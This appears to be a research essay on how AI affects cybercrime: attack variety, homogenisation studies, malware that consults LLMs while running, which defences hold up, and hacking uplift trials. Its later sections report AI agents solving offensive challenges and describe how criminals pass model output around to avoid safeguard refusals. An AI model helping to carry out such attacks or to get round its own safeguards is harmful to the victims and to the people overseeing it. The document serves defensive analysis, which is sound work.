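| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Misuse of Gemini, and breaches that Mandiant investigated | Trends and selected cases | Published May 2026 |
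| Martin, on the NCSC | Incidents at organisations in several sectors | A "marked rise" | September to November 2026 |

Forum studies include many people who talk about crime but achieve little, while a company's list of notable cases includes hardly any of them. If AI greatly helped one attacker in a hundred and did nothing for the rest, forum researchers could report little change while the company reported many successful attacks, and both would be accurate. Neither report would show how much total harm had increased.

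Hughes and colleagues' finding that AI had not transformed cybercrime was well supported for the open forums in 2025, but it is a much less reliable guide to the end of 2026. Their largest sample ends before the widespread adoption of vibe coding in January 2026, and their update ends before the rise that the NCSC reported.

Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish alarming findings. Hughes and colleagues warn that they benefit from presenting small experiments as a major trend. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) mixes evidence with advertising. It draws on the company's investigations and on data from more than 625,000 customers, which few academics could match, and its introduction says this gives Sophos "a vantage point few others hold". Biasini, whose employer sells security products, told Axios that companies should add their own protections because they can't trust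 the safeguards in AI models.

AI companies have mixed incentives to report misuse. The reports can embarrass them, but also advertise how capable their models are and how closely they watch their users. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models and that those models have strong safeguards. Outsiders can't check this because they can't see the accounts, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

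Academics can have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues are openly sceptical of the AI industry's claims and call their own paper "critical". Their favourable finding about safeguards is more persuasive because it isn't the conclusion one might expect from them. The same reasoning applies to the companies. Talos had little to gain from showing how badly some AI-built tools worked, and Anthropic weakened its own headline by admitting that its cases were unusual. These details deserve more trust than the general claims around them, as do specific facts that a victim or another investigator could contradict, such as the number of systems an attacker reached.

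## Does AI make attacks more varied or more alike?

The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 doesn't show whether attacks are becoming more varied, because the additional attacks could all follow the same plan. No published study appears to have directly measured variety across AI-assisted attackers. The available evidence comes from experiments with stories and ordinary software, and from what investigators have found in malware.

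### The case for more variety

People who expect more variety argue that AI makes it easy to rewrite malware, lets people adapt code to programming languages and systems they don't know, and draws more people into cybercrime. There is some evidence for each claim, but the three effects lead to different kinds of variation.

Making malware easier to rewrite mostly produces surface variation. Arctic Wolf Labs, the research arm of a security company, collected 22,331 files with signs of AI use between February 2025 and February 2026. Antivirus programs that look for features of known malware missed 39% of them entirely. Arctic Wolf suggests that these files were either avoiding detection or built in a new way. But some of the files in the collection didn't work, and a scanner's failure to flag a broken program is little evidence of criminals' inventiveness. Malware could also be rewritten easily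 before AI. The Allaple worm was automatically changing the appearance of its copies long before ChatGPT existed.

Adapting code to unfamiliar systems can produce functional variation, because it lets attackers reach victims they couldn't reach before. The French-speaking attacker in Talos's records, for example, used AI to turn published research into a working system for stealing passwords. Matt Olney of Cisco Talos thinks AI is letting attackers "handle more and different computers" (quoted in TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself*, 2026).

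Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes VoidLink, a set of malware components that a single developer built with a commercial AI coding tool. The components were so well engineered that researchers first thought a coordinated team had made them. VoidLink is good evidence that AI increases what one person can make, but it doesn't show that the developer made anything a team would not have.

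The claim about new people is the hardest to check. Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its files to known groups and believes most of the rest came from unknown or less skilled people. Comments in the code pointed to several language communities, whose files included different kinds of tools. Russian-language files included ransomware and control panels for rented malware, Turkish ones tools for testing malware against antivirus programs, and Indonesian ones tools for attacking websites. If AI brings in people from more places, they may choose different victims, and attacks would become more varied even if the code did not. But an unknown author isn't necessarily a newcomer, and these communities may have made the same kinds of tools before they used AI.

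Even if all three claims are true, attacks become more varied only if people use their new abilities to try different approaches, and they could all choose the same one.

### The case for less

The opposing argument is that many people consult the same few models, accept similar first answers, and then stop looking for alternatives.

Offenders seem to rely on a small number of models. Hughes and colleagues found that most of them used mainstream AI products, not tools made for crime. Some tools made for crime also depend on mainstream products. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that Xanthorox, an underground service that claims to have its own model, relies on commercial ones. In a subset of files that Arctic Wolf examined by hand, more than half had names beginning with "deepseek_", after a Chinese company's AI model. That figure probably exaggerates DeepSeek's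 share, because Arctic Wolf searched for files with such traces and would miss files that attackers had renamed.

The same traces suggest that many people accept what the model gives them. They kept the file names it suggested, and some left in the markers that DeepSeek adds when it cites a web page. Several of the broken programs contained the same basic mistake, an attempt to load a Windows program as if it were a component of the Python programming language. Arctic Wolf sees these failures as part of a learning process in which people keep asking the model until something works.

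There is less evidence that AI stops criminals from exploring alternatives. Hughes and colleagues draw on research into innovation, which finds that people in other fields often copy an early success without exploring the full range of possibilities. This happens with all kinds of technology, and AI could strengthen the tendency because someone who gets a working program in a few minutes has little reason to look for another. But nobody has followed a group of offenders to see whether they try fewer approaches once they start using AI.

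AI's effect on variety also depends on what people would have done without it. A skilled programmer who would have designed something original may settle for a model's standard solution, which reduces variety, but a beginner who would have downloaded the same script as everyone else may end up with something slightly different, which increases it. Many offenders already relied on ready-made tools, so there is less originality for AI to reduce among them than among novelists.

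### Experiments with stories and code

The best-known early evidence that AI makes people's work more alike, which researchers call homogenisation, comes from fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI-generated ideas improved writers' individual stories but made the stories more like one another. Testing one writer at a time would not have revealed this loss of variety. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) lists the study with several later ones that found similar effects in brainstorming, scientific writing and social media.

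AI may make attacks more alike partly because models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per question from each. Individual models often repeated themselves, and the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82%. These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison to people's answers, because two answers to the same question will look somewhat alike even if they make different points.

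Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, made that comparison for computer code. They took 1,000 problems from programming competitions, asked 24 models for 50 solutions to each, and compared the correct ones with an average of about 26 human solutions per problem. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which resembles the effective number of types but also accounts for how similar the types are. It ranges from 1, when all the solutions are identical, to the number of solutions, when they have nothing in common.

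The human solutions scored 14.27. The most varied model scored 4.84, about a third as much, even though it made roughly twice as many attempts as there were human solutions. For each problem, Jangra and Muresan also picked two human solutions that used different methods. The models tended to favour the method that was more popular among people (a correlation of about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match).

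The models could use methods other than the ones they normally used, but not reliably. When Jangra and Muresan named one of these other methods, the match between a model's solutions and that method rose from 15.4% to 34.7%. When they named the method the model already tended to use, the match was 93.8%.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these scores suggest. The researchers cut the human solutions to each problem from a typical 185 to a much smaller set, partly by picking ones that differed from one another, which may have raised the human score. They also measured similarity with a small model trained to imitate larger models' judgements, and its results matched those judgements only moderately well. Most of the 24 models tested were small or several years old. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger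 models write code that is less similar to other models' code, so the best current models might do better.

A more basic limitation is that Jangra and Muresan tested models working alone, while most attackers are people who use models and can reject or change their output. Burtch studied what people finally submitted, using 61,565 programs published for 285 competitions on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests, between 2019 and mid-2026. Burtch compared the programs within each contest in two ways: by the literal wording of their code, and with a model that places programs close together when they are meant to do the same thing in the same way.

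After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the wording of programs became more alike. The average difference between programs had been steady at about 0.78, on a scale where 0 means identical, but then began to fall by 0.0017 a month. By mid-2026 it had fallen by roughly a tenth. The approaches people took did not change significantly. Contestants who had been active before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners can't explain it.

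The clearest case of convergence was in the choice of seed, an arbitrary starting number that programmers often set so that others can reproduce the random steps in a program. Many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share of seeded programs that use 42 had been rising slowly for years, then more than doubled after ChatGPT's release and reached 91.9% in May 2026.

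Variable names and the commands for loading data converged, but the choice of machine-learning method did not. Burtch's explanation is that people still make the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. Approaches were somewhat more similar in contests where more programs had AI-written comments, so they may have converged a little too, although this effect was only about half as large as the effect on wording.

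The two studies suggest that methods converge more as people delegate more, because models left to themselves tend to choose the popular method, while people who make the choice stay varied. Burtch expects approaches to become more alike when users care only about the result or think the model knows better. That describes some attackers, such as the bulk emailer who delegated nearly everything by telling an AI model "u do it". In November 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work on their own. If that continues, Burtch's reassuring result will apply to fewer attackers.

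### Using several models and editing the results

Attackers might get more variety by asking several models and editing the answers. Jangra and Muresan tested the use of several models by combining solutions from all 24, which raised the score from 4.84 to 6.69, still less than half the human figure. A single model scored higher, at 8.83, when they repeatedly asked it for a solution unlike its previous ones. Doing the same with three models raised the score only to 9.53, at three times the cost.

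In a comparison of 25 AI solutions with 25 human ones, the single model that kept looking for alternatives reached about 70% of the human variety, so anyone who asked for variety could get most of it. But the researchers wanted variety for its own sake, while an attacker wants something that works and has no reason to ask for alternatives if the first attempt succeeds.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* also found that combining models makes code more varied, but most of the added variety was superficial. Its conclusion about prompts is more pessimistic, namely that changing them isn't enough without also changing models. The disagreement may come from how the researchers changed their prompts, since rewording a request is different from demanding a new solution.

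*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written code, offers three untested explanations for why different models write similar programs. The models learn from much of the same public code, they have similar designs, and competition problems have only a few good solutions. The last explanation can't account for why people wrote much more varied programs for the same kind of problem. The shared training data and similar designs are therefore more likely causes, and both would also affect AI-written malware.

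Real users may also get more variety than the experiments suggest, without trying. Researchers usually send a model the same request many times, while attackers each write their own. Jangra and Muresan cite a study by Narula and colleagues (2026) that found that incidental details in a request, such as a project's name or a colour theme, could substantially change the method a model used. The study covered only 11 tasks, but it implies that many people asking for the same thing in their own words would get a wider range of programs than one person repeating the same request.

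Editing AI output can add further variety, mostly when the people doing it know what to change. Arctic Wolf tracked six generations of NyxStealer, a password-stealing program for rent. Its developers used AI for much of the structure but deliberately refined each version. Their changes made NyxStealer less like other products but did little to make one customer's copy different from another's, because the developers supplied them all.

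### Do these results apply to crime?

Sameness matters more for some tasks than for others. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that two answers are functionally different only if a user would find the difference meaningful for the task. Readers want stories with different plots, not just different words. In mathematics, people may welcome several methods but want the same answer every time.

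By that standard, the results on stories carry over poorly to most attacks, because an attack that copies an earlier one can still harm a new victim, while a story that reuses a plot adds little for readers. The results are more relevant to scams and deceptive emails, where the text is part of the attack. Even there, criminals may try to counteract the sameness, since Hughes and colleagues found offenders using AI to hide signs of automation.

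Results on code are more relevant, because malware is code. They make it likely that programs written by different attackers using AI will share names, structure and other routine details. They are weaker evidence about whether those programs will do different things, because programmers in a competition all get the same problem, while attackers choose their own goals and targets. Whether someone attacks a bank or a hospital may depend on money, politics or opportunity, and AI may not influence that choice.

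Criminals' incentives also differ from those of Kaggle contestants, who gain by outdoing one another. An attacker who succeeds with the same method as fifty others still gets paid, so criminals could converge more than contestants did. But attackers have to get past security software, which gives them a reason to differ that neither writers nor contestants have. The experiments can't show which of these pressures is stronger.

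Arctic Wolf's study comes closest to measuring malware from many AI-assisted attackers. The files differed enough for ordinary antivirus programs to miss 39% of them. But when the researchers ran some of the files in a laboratory, many behaved in familiar and predictable ways. The files also shared stylistic habits that came from the models, whether the author was a state-backed group or a petty criminal. This suggests that AI was producing a good deal of surface variation but much less variation in what the malware did.

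The study has several weaknesses as a test of that idea. Arctic Wolf found the files by searching for signs of AI, so the files were bound to share those signs. It did not compare them with a similar collection of malware written without AI, which might have behaved just as predictably. It also sells products that detect malware by its behaviour, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

The search would also have missed attackers who left no visible traces of AI use. Check Point learned how VoidLink was written only because its developer made a security mistake, not from the malware itself. Attackers who can hide their use of AI may also be the most capable of writing new kinds of malware. If so, a collection of files with obvious signs of AI would make AI-assisted malware look more uniform and less sophisticated than it is.

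### Malware that consults a model while running

In most of these cases, a person used AI before the attack, and the finished program stayed the same. Some recent malware instead contacts an AI model from the victim's computer and acts on the reply, so in principle a single program could behave differently on every machine it infects.

In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had begun using such malware in real operations, including tools that "dynamically alter behavior mid-execution". APT28, a group backed by the Russian state, used one example, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Google called it the first malware it had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator and queried a model for commands to gather information about the computer and copy the user's documents.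 The exact commands could vary while serving the same purpose.

This kind of malware is easy to overcount because one program can be reported under two names. PROMPTSTEAL appears to be the same malware as LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. Both obtained commands from a model through the same online service.

Another program, PROMPTFLUX, used Google's Gemini model to try to change its own code and avoid detection. Such changes would be surface variation. Larsen's *AI-Enabled Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, a summary by a member of Google's team, describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental, so the program is weak evidence of variety in actual attacks.

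PROMPTSPY, which Google described in May 2026, comes closer to functional variation. It uses a model to interpret the state of the victim's system and produce commands to suit it. A program that can adjust to unfamiliar machines may succeed where one with a fixed list of commands would fail. This lets a single attacker reach a wider range of victims, but the attacker's goal stays the same.

In September 2026 Cisco Talos reported a program that leaves even more decisions to AI models. CLOSEDQUORUM, described in *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), is Windows malware meant to steal passwords and cryptocurrency. It queries up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) about what to do next and takes the action with the most votes. It has no built-in way for a human to give it commands while it runs. Fetterman believes it is the first publicly documented Windows malware of this kind.

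The program's design limits the variety of its attacks, even though it uses four models. The models can choose only from a limited set of actions that the developer provided, so they can't invent a new kind of attack. Voting narrows the range further, because an unusual suggestion from one model loses if the other three choose the standard action. *DivAlgo* found that models tend to choose the same popular methods, and a majority vote would strengthen that tendency. Using four models does make the program more reliable for the attacker, since it can keep running if one of the services is unavailable, as TechSpot notes.

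Nobody has shown that CLOSEDQUORUM works in practice. The version that Talos found in public lacked the credentials to contact the models, so Fetterman could study its code but did not see a complete run. Talos connected the developer to 2025 forum posts about credit-card fraud, but has not confirmed any attack on a real victim.

Malware of this kind also remains rare. Fetterman told *Wired*, in an interview quoted by TechSpot, that he had expected a "big boom of AI-enabled malware" after LAMEHUG. When he reviewed the field about a year later, he found only about nine named families, some of them researchers' demonstrations. The security company ESET mistook one of these demonstrations, a university project called PromptLock, for a real threat, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*. Talos has since found about 20 more examples with its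 new tool for tracking such malware.

Arctic Wolf's figure looks far larger, with nearly 1,800 of its files, or about 8%, containing code for contacting a model while running. The two counts don't necessarily conflict, because many files can belong to one family and the companies used different search methods. Arctic Wolf also found that most of these programs used AI for simple tasks such as making up names or writing messages. Thousands of files may therefore have different names and messages but differ very little in what they do.

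Agent frameworks may matter more than any of these programs, because they let a model plan and carry out much of an attack from outside the victim's network. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a case from Google's September 2026 research in which attackers used AI agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details in bulk. The operation took less than six hours, which is remarkably fast, but criminals have long tried to steal passwords in bulk.

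An AI agent can take a different route through each network it enters, so two attacks with the same framework may look different to the victims. But attackers who share a framework also share its methods and weaknesses. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using Artex and several similar frameworks, so they haven't all settled on one. Google has not published how many attacks involve each framework, so the effective number of frameworks is unknown.

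### More attacks, less variety

An invented example shows how AI could increase the number of attacks while making them less varied. Before AI, 100 attacks are split evenly among ten approaches, so the effective number of approaches is 10. Afterwards, there are 200 attacks, half of which use one approach that models often suggest, while the rest are split evenly among the other nine.

The effective number falls to 1/(0.25 + 0.028), or about 3.6. The number of attacks has doubled, and variety has fallen by almost two-thirds.

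Defenders now face more attacks of every kind, even though variety has fallen. Each of the nine less popular approaches accounts for about 11 attacks, up from 10, but two attacks chosen at random are much more likely than before to use the same approach.

The result also depends on what the other attackers do and how one measures variety. The table's number of typical approaches is the order 1 measure, which gives more weight to rare types than the effective number does.

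| Situation | Attacks | Approaches | Typical approaches | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, evenly divided | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half use one approach, and the rest divide among nine others | 200 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Half use one approach, and each of the rest uses a different one | 200 | 101 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Everyone divides evenly among the original ten | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

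The third situation combines the arguments for more and for less variety. AI leads half of the attackers to the same approach but helps each of the others find a new one. The number of approaches rises from 10 to 101 and the number of typical approaches doubles, yet the effective number falls to 4.0. The effective number can't exceed 4 while half of all attacks use the same approach, however many approaches the other attackers use. Two analysts could therefore draw opposite conclusions about variety from the same 200 attacks, and both be correct by the measure they chose.

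The evidence fits a mixture of this kind better than a uniform change. People who delegate most of their choices to a model probably end up with common solutions, while people with skill or unusual aims can use the same models to do things they couldn't do before. Nobody knows how large each group is. Finding out would require comparable samples of attacks from before and after AI became common, sorted by what the attacks did and whom they affected. The samples would have to include attacks with no visible trace of AI, or they would miss developers like VoidLink's.

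## When does variety defeat a defence?

Whether variety helps attackers depends on which part of an attack varies and which part the defence relies on. A defence that recognises known files has to identify each of a hundred different-looking attacks separately. But if all of them need the same thing to succeed, a defence that blocks it stops them all.

The simplest defences work only against attacks that resemble known ones. A blocklist stops files whose fingerprints match known malware, and a signature identifies files that contain a distinctive part of it. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that security products commonly try these first because they are fast and precise. Next, machine-learning models examine the file without running it. If they are also inconclusive, the program runs and a behavioural detector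 monitors what it does, by which time the computer may already be infected.

Other defences restrict the access an attack needs or make it harder for the attacker to collect money, so they don't have to recognise the attack.

| Defence | What it relies on | Effect of surface variation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklists and signatures | A match with known malware | Severe | New files get through until someone updates the list |
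| Models that examine files | Resemblance to past malware | Often serious | Malware and ordinary software both change |
| Behavioural detectors | What a program does | Small | A program may behave differently on different computers |
| Limits on access | A permission, login or route that the attack needs | Almost none | Routes that the limit doesn't cover |
| Recovery tools for ransomware | The attacker's key | None | A different key |

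### Detectors that age

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested how well models that examine Windows files detect malware in newer programs. They trained 30 models on about 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier, then tested them on other programs from the same collection and on 125,921 programs dated between 2019 and April 2022. Their main measure was the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of malware a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

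The best model, which used features chosen by experts, scored 0.99 on the older programs and 0.78 on the newer ones. A neural network that read the raw contents of files fell from 0.99 to 0.52. Of the 29 models other than the best, 24 scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on the newer programs.

Time probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The newer programs came from a different collection, and the performance of the six models that lasted best went up and down from one period to the next instead of getting steadily worse. The programs' dates came from the files themselves and may be wrong. Nobody updated the models during the test, whereas security companies update theirs regularly.

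Detectors seem to age more slowly when they compare what code does. *AsmRAG* (2026) describes one that looks for known malware with similar functions, and tests it on files first seen between June 2023 and December 2024. Its F1 score fell from 0.968 on the earliest quarter of the files to 0.951 on the latest. The score of a detector that used general features of the files fell further, from 0.948 to 0.905.

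*Moirae* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a test on Android apps. One detector trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 was 92% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5% accurate on those from 2021. Moirae, which uses AI agents to run each app and assess its behaviour, stayed between about 87 and 92% accurate. It still missed nearly a quarter of the malicious apps from 2021, probably because some did nothing harmful during the test. In both papers, the developers tested their own detectors, and the training data for Moirae's AI models may have included information about malware from after 2016, which would give them an advantage over the older detectors.

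A detector can also fail because malware has become plainer. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious versions of npm packages and 7,288 legitimate packages. The performance of one machine-learning detector fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, because attackers had started writing short, simple code that was harder to distinguish from legitimate packages. In about 80% of the malicious versions, attackers made no attempt to avoid detection, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of compulsory scanning before publication. However, the machine-learning detector was trained on only 102 examples, so its decline is weak evidence about better-trained tools.

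Some attacks get past defences even though they are not new. Woollacott reports that the Shai-Hulud file that got past npm's scanner in September 2026 was an exact copy of one from May, although npm held each new package for 5 to 15 minutes to check it.

### From the laboratory to real computers

Laboratory tests can make behavioural detectors look far better than they are. Kaya and colleagues compared results from sandboxes (isolated test machines) with about a million records of programs running on real computers. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless programs.

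Three published detection methods caught about 95% of malware in sandbox tests. Detectors trained in sandboxes caught only about 17% on real computers. Training on records from real computers raised this to 49%, and further improvements raised it only to 52%.

Part of the drop came from the choice of malware. The real-world records covered only malware that a security company's defences had missed at the time, which is harder to classify than average. Adjusting the sandbox tests for this reduced the 95% to about 60%. The same program also behaved differently on different computers, while related samples behaved almost identically in a sandbox. Attackers may therefore get some variation in behaviour without trying.

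Despite these results, security products may miss far less than half of all malware, because earlier stages can stop most malicious files before they reach the behavioural detector. Suppose those stages stop 95 of every 100 malicious files and the behavioural detector catches 49% of the remaining five. Only two or three get through. If surface variation reduces the number stopped early to 80, 20 files reach the behavioural detector and about ten get through. The detector might catch a larger share of these, because the extra files would be ordinary malware with a new appearance. But surface variation can still let more attacks through without fooling the behavioural detector, because more files reach it.

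### What descendants inherit

Copying can help defenders, because people who copy malware also copy its flaws. Li and colleagues found this among programs that reused Mydoom's code. Victims of the Babuk ransomware also benefited from copying, but in a different way.

In October 2021 the security company Avast released a free tool that recovered files locked by Babuk ransomware. It didn't work for victims of Tortilla, a variant that appeared soon after Babuk's source code leaked. Vumetric's *Decryptor for Babuk ransomware variant released after hacker arrested* (2024) explains that Tortilla used a different private key, the secret value needed to unlock the files.

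Cisco Talos helped Dutch police find and arrest Tortilla's operator, and obtained the operator's unlocking program during the police operation. Talos extracted the key and gave it to Avast. Tortilla still locked files in much the same way as Babuk, so Avast could add the key to its existing Babuk tool instead of building a new one. According to *Babuk Tortilla*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the operator had used one key for every attack, so recovering it helped all of Tortilla's victims. The updated tool contains every known Babuk key, so victims don't have to choose between separate tools for different Babuk descendants.

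The decryption tool can't help victims whose attacker's key is still secret, though, and Talos has documented ten groups that used the leaked code. Adding Tortilla's key took more than two years and required an arrest. Avast (2024) reports blocking more than 5,600 targeted Babuk attacks since 2021, which shows roughly how often criminals used the malware but not how many victims recovered their files.

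A recovery tool reduces attackers' income because victims who can unlock their files have less reason to pay. Attackers can't get around this by changing the ransomware's name or ransom note, but they can by finding a new way to put pressure on victims. If they also threaten to publish stolen files, as the Maze group did, some victims may pay even though they can recover everything.

AI could make inherited flaws less common, since an attacker can ask a model to write a program instead of copying someone else's. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) compares real malicious scripts with AI-written versions of them. The AI versions often had quite different text but still behaved as intended. This variation is a problem for signatures but should affect detectors that monitor behaviour much less.

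However, AI-written programs have their own flaws. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025), a large comparison of ordinary software, found that AI-written code had more security flaws, was shorter and used a less varied vocabulary. These results may not hold for malware or for newer models. But Arctic Wolf found the same basic mistake in several broken AI-assisted malware files. If a model repeats a flaw in code it writes for many attackers, defenders could find that flaw across programs whose developers never shared code.

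### Blocking a route that many attacks share

Malicious npm packages have many different names, but most start working in the same way. In Guo and colleagues' collection, 81.6% of the malicious versions included commands that npm runs automatically when someone installs the package. Two of the 22 rules in GuardDog, a detection tool, accounted for more than 90% of its detections, and one of those two rules looked for misuse of these install commands.

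GitHub, which maintains npm, announced in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (June 2026) that the next major version would stop running install scripts from other people's packages unless the user allowed them. It would also stop fetching packages from certain outside sources by default. These changes don't depend on recognising malware, so they affect a new malicious package as much as an old one.

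GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) confirms that npm 12 includes the changes. Robert's *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code* uses npm's records to date the release to 8 July. A rival tool, pnpm, had disabled install scripts 18 months earlier.

The new default protects only people who have upgraded and who don't approve a harmful script. The other 18% of the malicious versions in Guo and colleagues' collection had no install commands, and attackers may use such commands less now that npm blocks them. The change also doesn't prevent anyone from publishing malware. The September copies of Shai-Hulud appeared two months after npm 12, although people using npm 12 may have had some protection from them.

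Other measures make it harder to get malware into an established package. GitHub now prevents important npm accounts from making changes for 72 hours after someone alters the account's email address or uses a recovery code, which gives the real owner time to react. Since May, package maintainers have also had the option to require a person's approval before a new version becomes public. Around January 2027, GitHub expects to stop access tokens that skip the second login check from publishing packages directly. A worm that spreads by stealing such tokens would then need a person to approve each new infected version, however much its code had changed.

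Limits on access can have gaps too. *A 16-year-old default flipped off on July 8* (Rojas, 2026) reports that in October researchers found a flaw in npm's newer system for verifying publishers that left more than 1,500 packages vulnerable. GitHub has since tightened the system. An attacker using that flaw would have benefited from a new way in rather than from malware that looked different.

The NCSC said that ordinary good practice, which includes restricting access, would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen.

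### When small differences wear defenders down

Variety can still take up defenders' time when each attack is ordinary. To build their collection, Guo and colleagues had three experts check 7,787 suspected malicious versions, which took about 287 hours in total. Software had already flagged the suspicious parts of the code, but the experts still had to reject 1,367 versions that were not malicious.

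Exact copies made a later stage of the work easier. The researchers extracted 17,285 passages of suspicious code, but only 5,699 were distinct, largely because attackers had reused the same code under new package names. Simple matching would not have removed the copies if each had differed slightly.

False alarms add to defenders' work. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) report in *One Detector Fits All* that PyPI, the library for Python packages, began a trial of malware scanning in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. They tested their own detector on 91,949 packages collected from PyPI over 37 days, about 2,500 a day. When set to keep false alarms very rare, it found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised 2.18 false alarms a day, few enough for someone to review in minutes.

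At the 1% false-alarm rate that Kaya and colleagues used, PyPI would have had about 25 false alarms a day. The best tool in Guo and colleagues' test gave a language model examples of known malware to compare with each package. It still wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 legitimate packages, a rate that would give a library of PyPI's size about 37 false alarms a day. The true number might be lower, because Guo and colleagues used popular packages, which cause more false alarms than typical ones.

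Varied malware makes it harder to catch attacks without flagging harmless software. A detector that accepts only close matches to known malware will miss unfamiliar versions, but accepting looser matches will cause more false alarms. A company that monitors only the packages it uses can tolerate a looser setting. Montaruli and colleagues tested one on 1,596 packages at a large software company, and it produced only 1.24 false alarms a day.

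Updating detectors also takes time. *EMBER2024* (2025) includes 6,315 malicious files, gathered over 64 weeks, that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first. The researchers deliberately looked for such files, so the figure doesn't measure how often detection fails, but it does show that some malware goes undetected until companies update their products.

Suppose a team can examine 40 files a day and one ordinary attack arrives as 200 slightly different files. Checking them all takes five days, and a new attack that arrives just afterwards has to wait until the team has finished. But if the team can quickly establish that all 200 do the same thing, it can treat them as one case and issue one warning. The harm from surface variation therefore depends partly on how well defenders can group related files and on how many files their detectors miss.

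## What do uplift studies measure, and what do they leave out?

Uplift studies measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, then compare the two groups' results. Random assignment should make the groups similar in skill and motivation, so a large enough difference between them is probably due to the AI. Attacks on real victims don't allow this comparison, because researchers can't observe how well the same attacker would have done without AI.

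*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes two other ways to test whether a model could help criminals. Developers can give the model automated tests or ask experts to play the attacker. Neither method normally includes a group working without AI, so neither measures uplift directly.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, which ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Seven examined whether AI could help someone cause serious harm. Three will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

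### Hacking with a chatbot

The main published trial on hacking comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, which ran it for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The tasks involved working with networks, breaking into operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. Half the participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

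AI made little clear difference to whether people completed an attack. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds. Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices gained more. Dividing 157 people by skill and access to AI leaves small groups, in which even an 18-point gap may be due to chance.

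Novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI taught people some basics or encouraged them to keep going, rather than helping much at every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. The speed comparison also leaves out people who didn't finish. Those who finished with AI may have differed from those who finished without it, in which case random assignment no longer makes the two groups comparable.

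The models' safeguards slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times. In a criminal community, one person who gets a useful program from a model can share it with others, who then never face the refusal.

### Agents on the same challenges

RAND's researchers later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had eight hours. The researchers put no real knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

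The second study used newer models, and agents instead of chatbots, so comparing the two studies can't show how much each change contributed to the difference in results. But the agent used models that were available in April 2026, and RAND didn't publish the original trial until late May, so the trial's main finding was already a poor guide to current AI when it appeared.

The follow-up is close to a test of a model working alone, which is now the usual way to measure hacking ability. UK AISI gives models "capture-the-flag" challenges, where they exploit a weakness to find hidden text, and "ranges", which are simulated networks that take many steps to break into. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had finished before,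 in 3 of 10.

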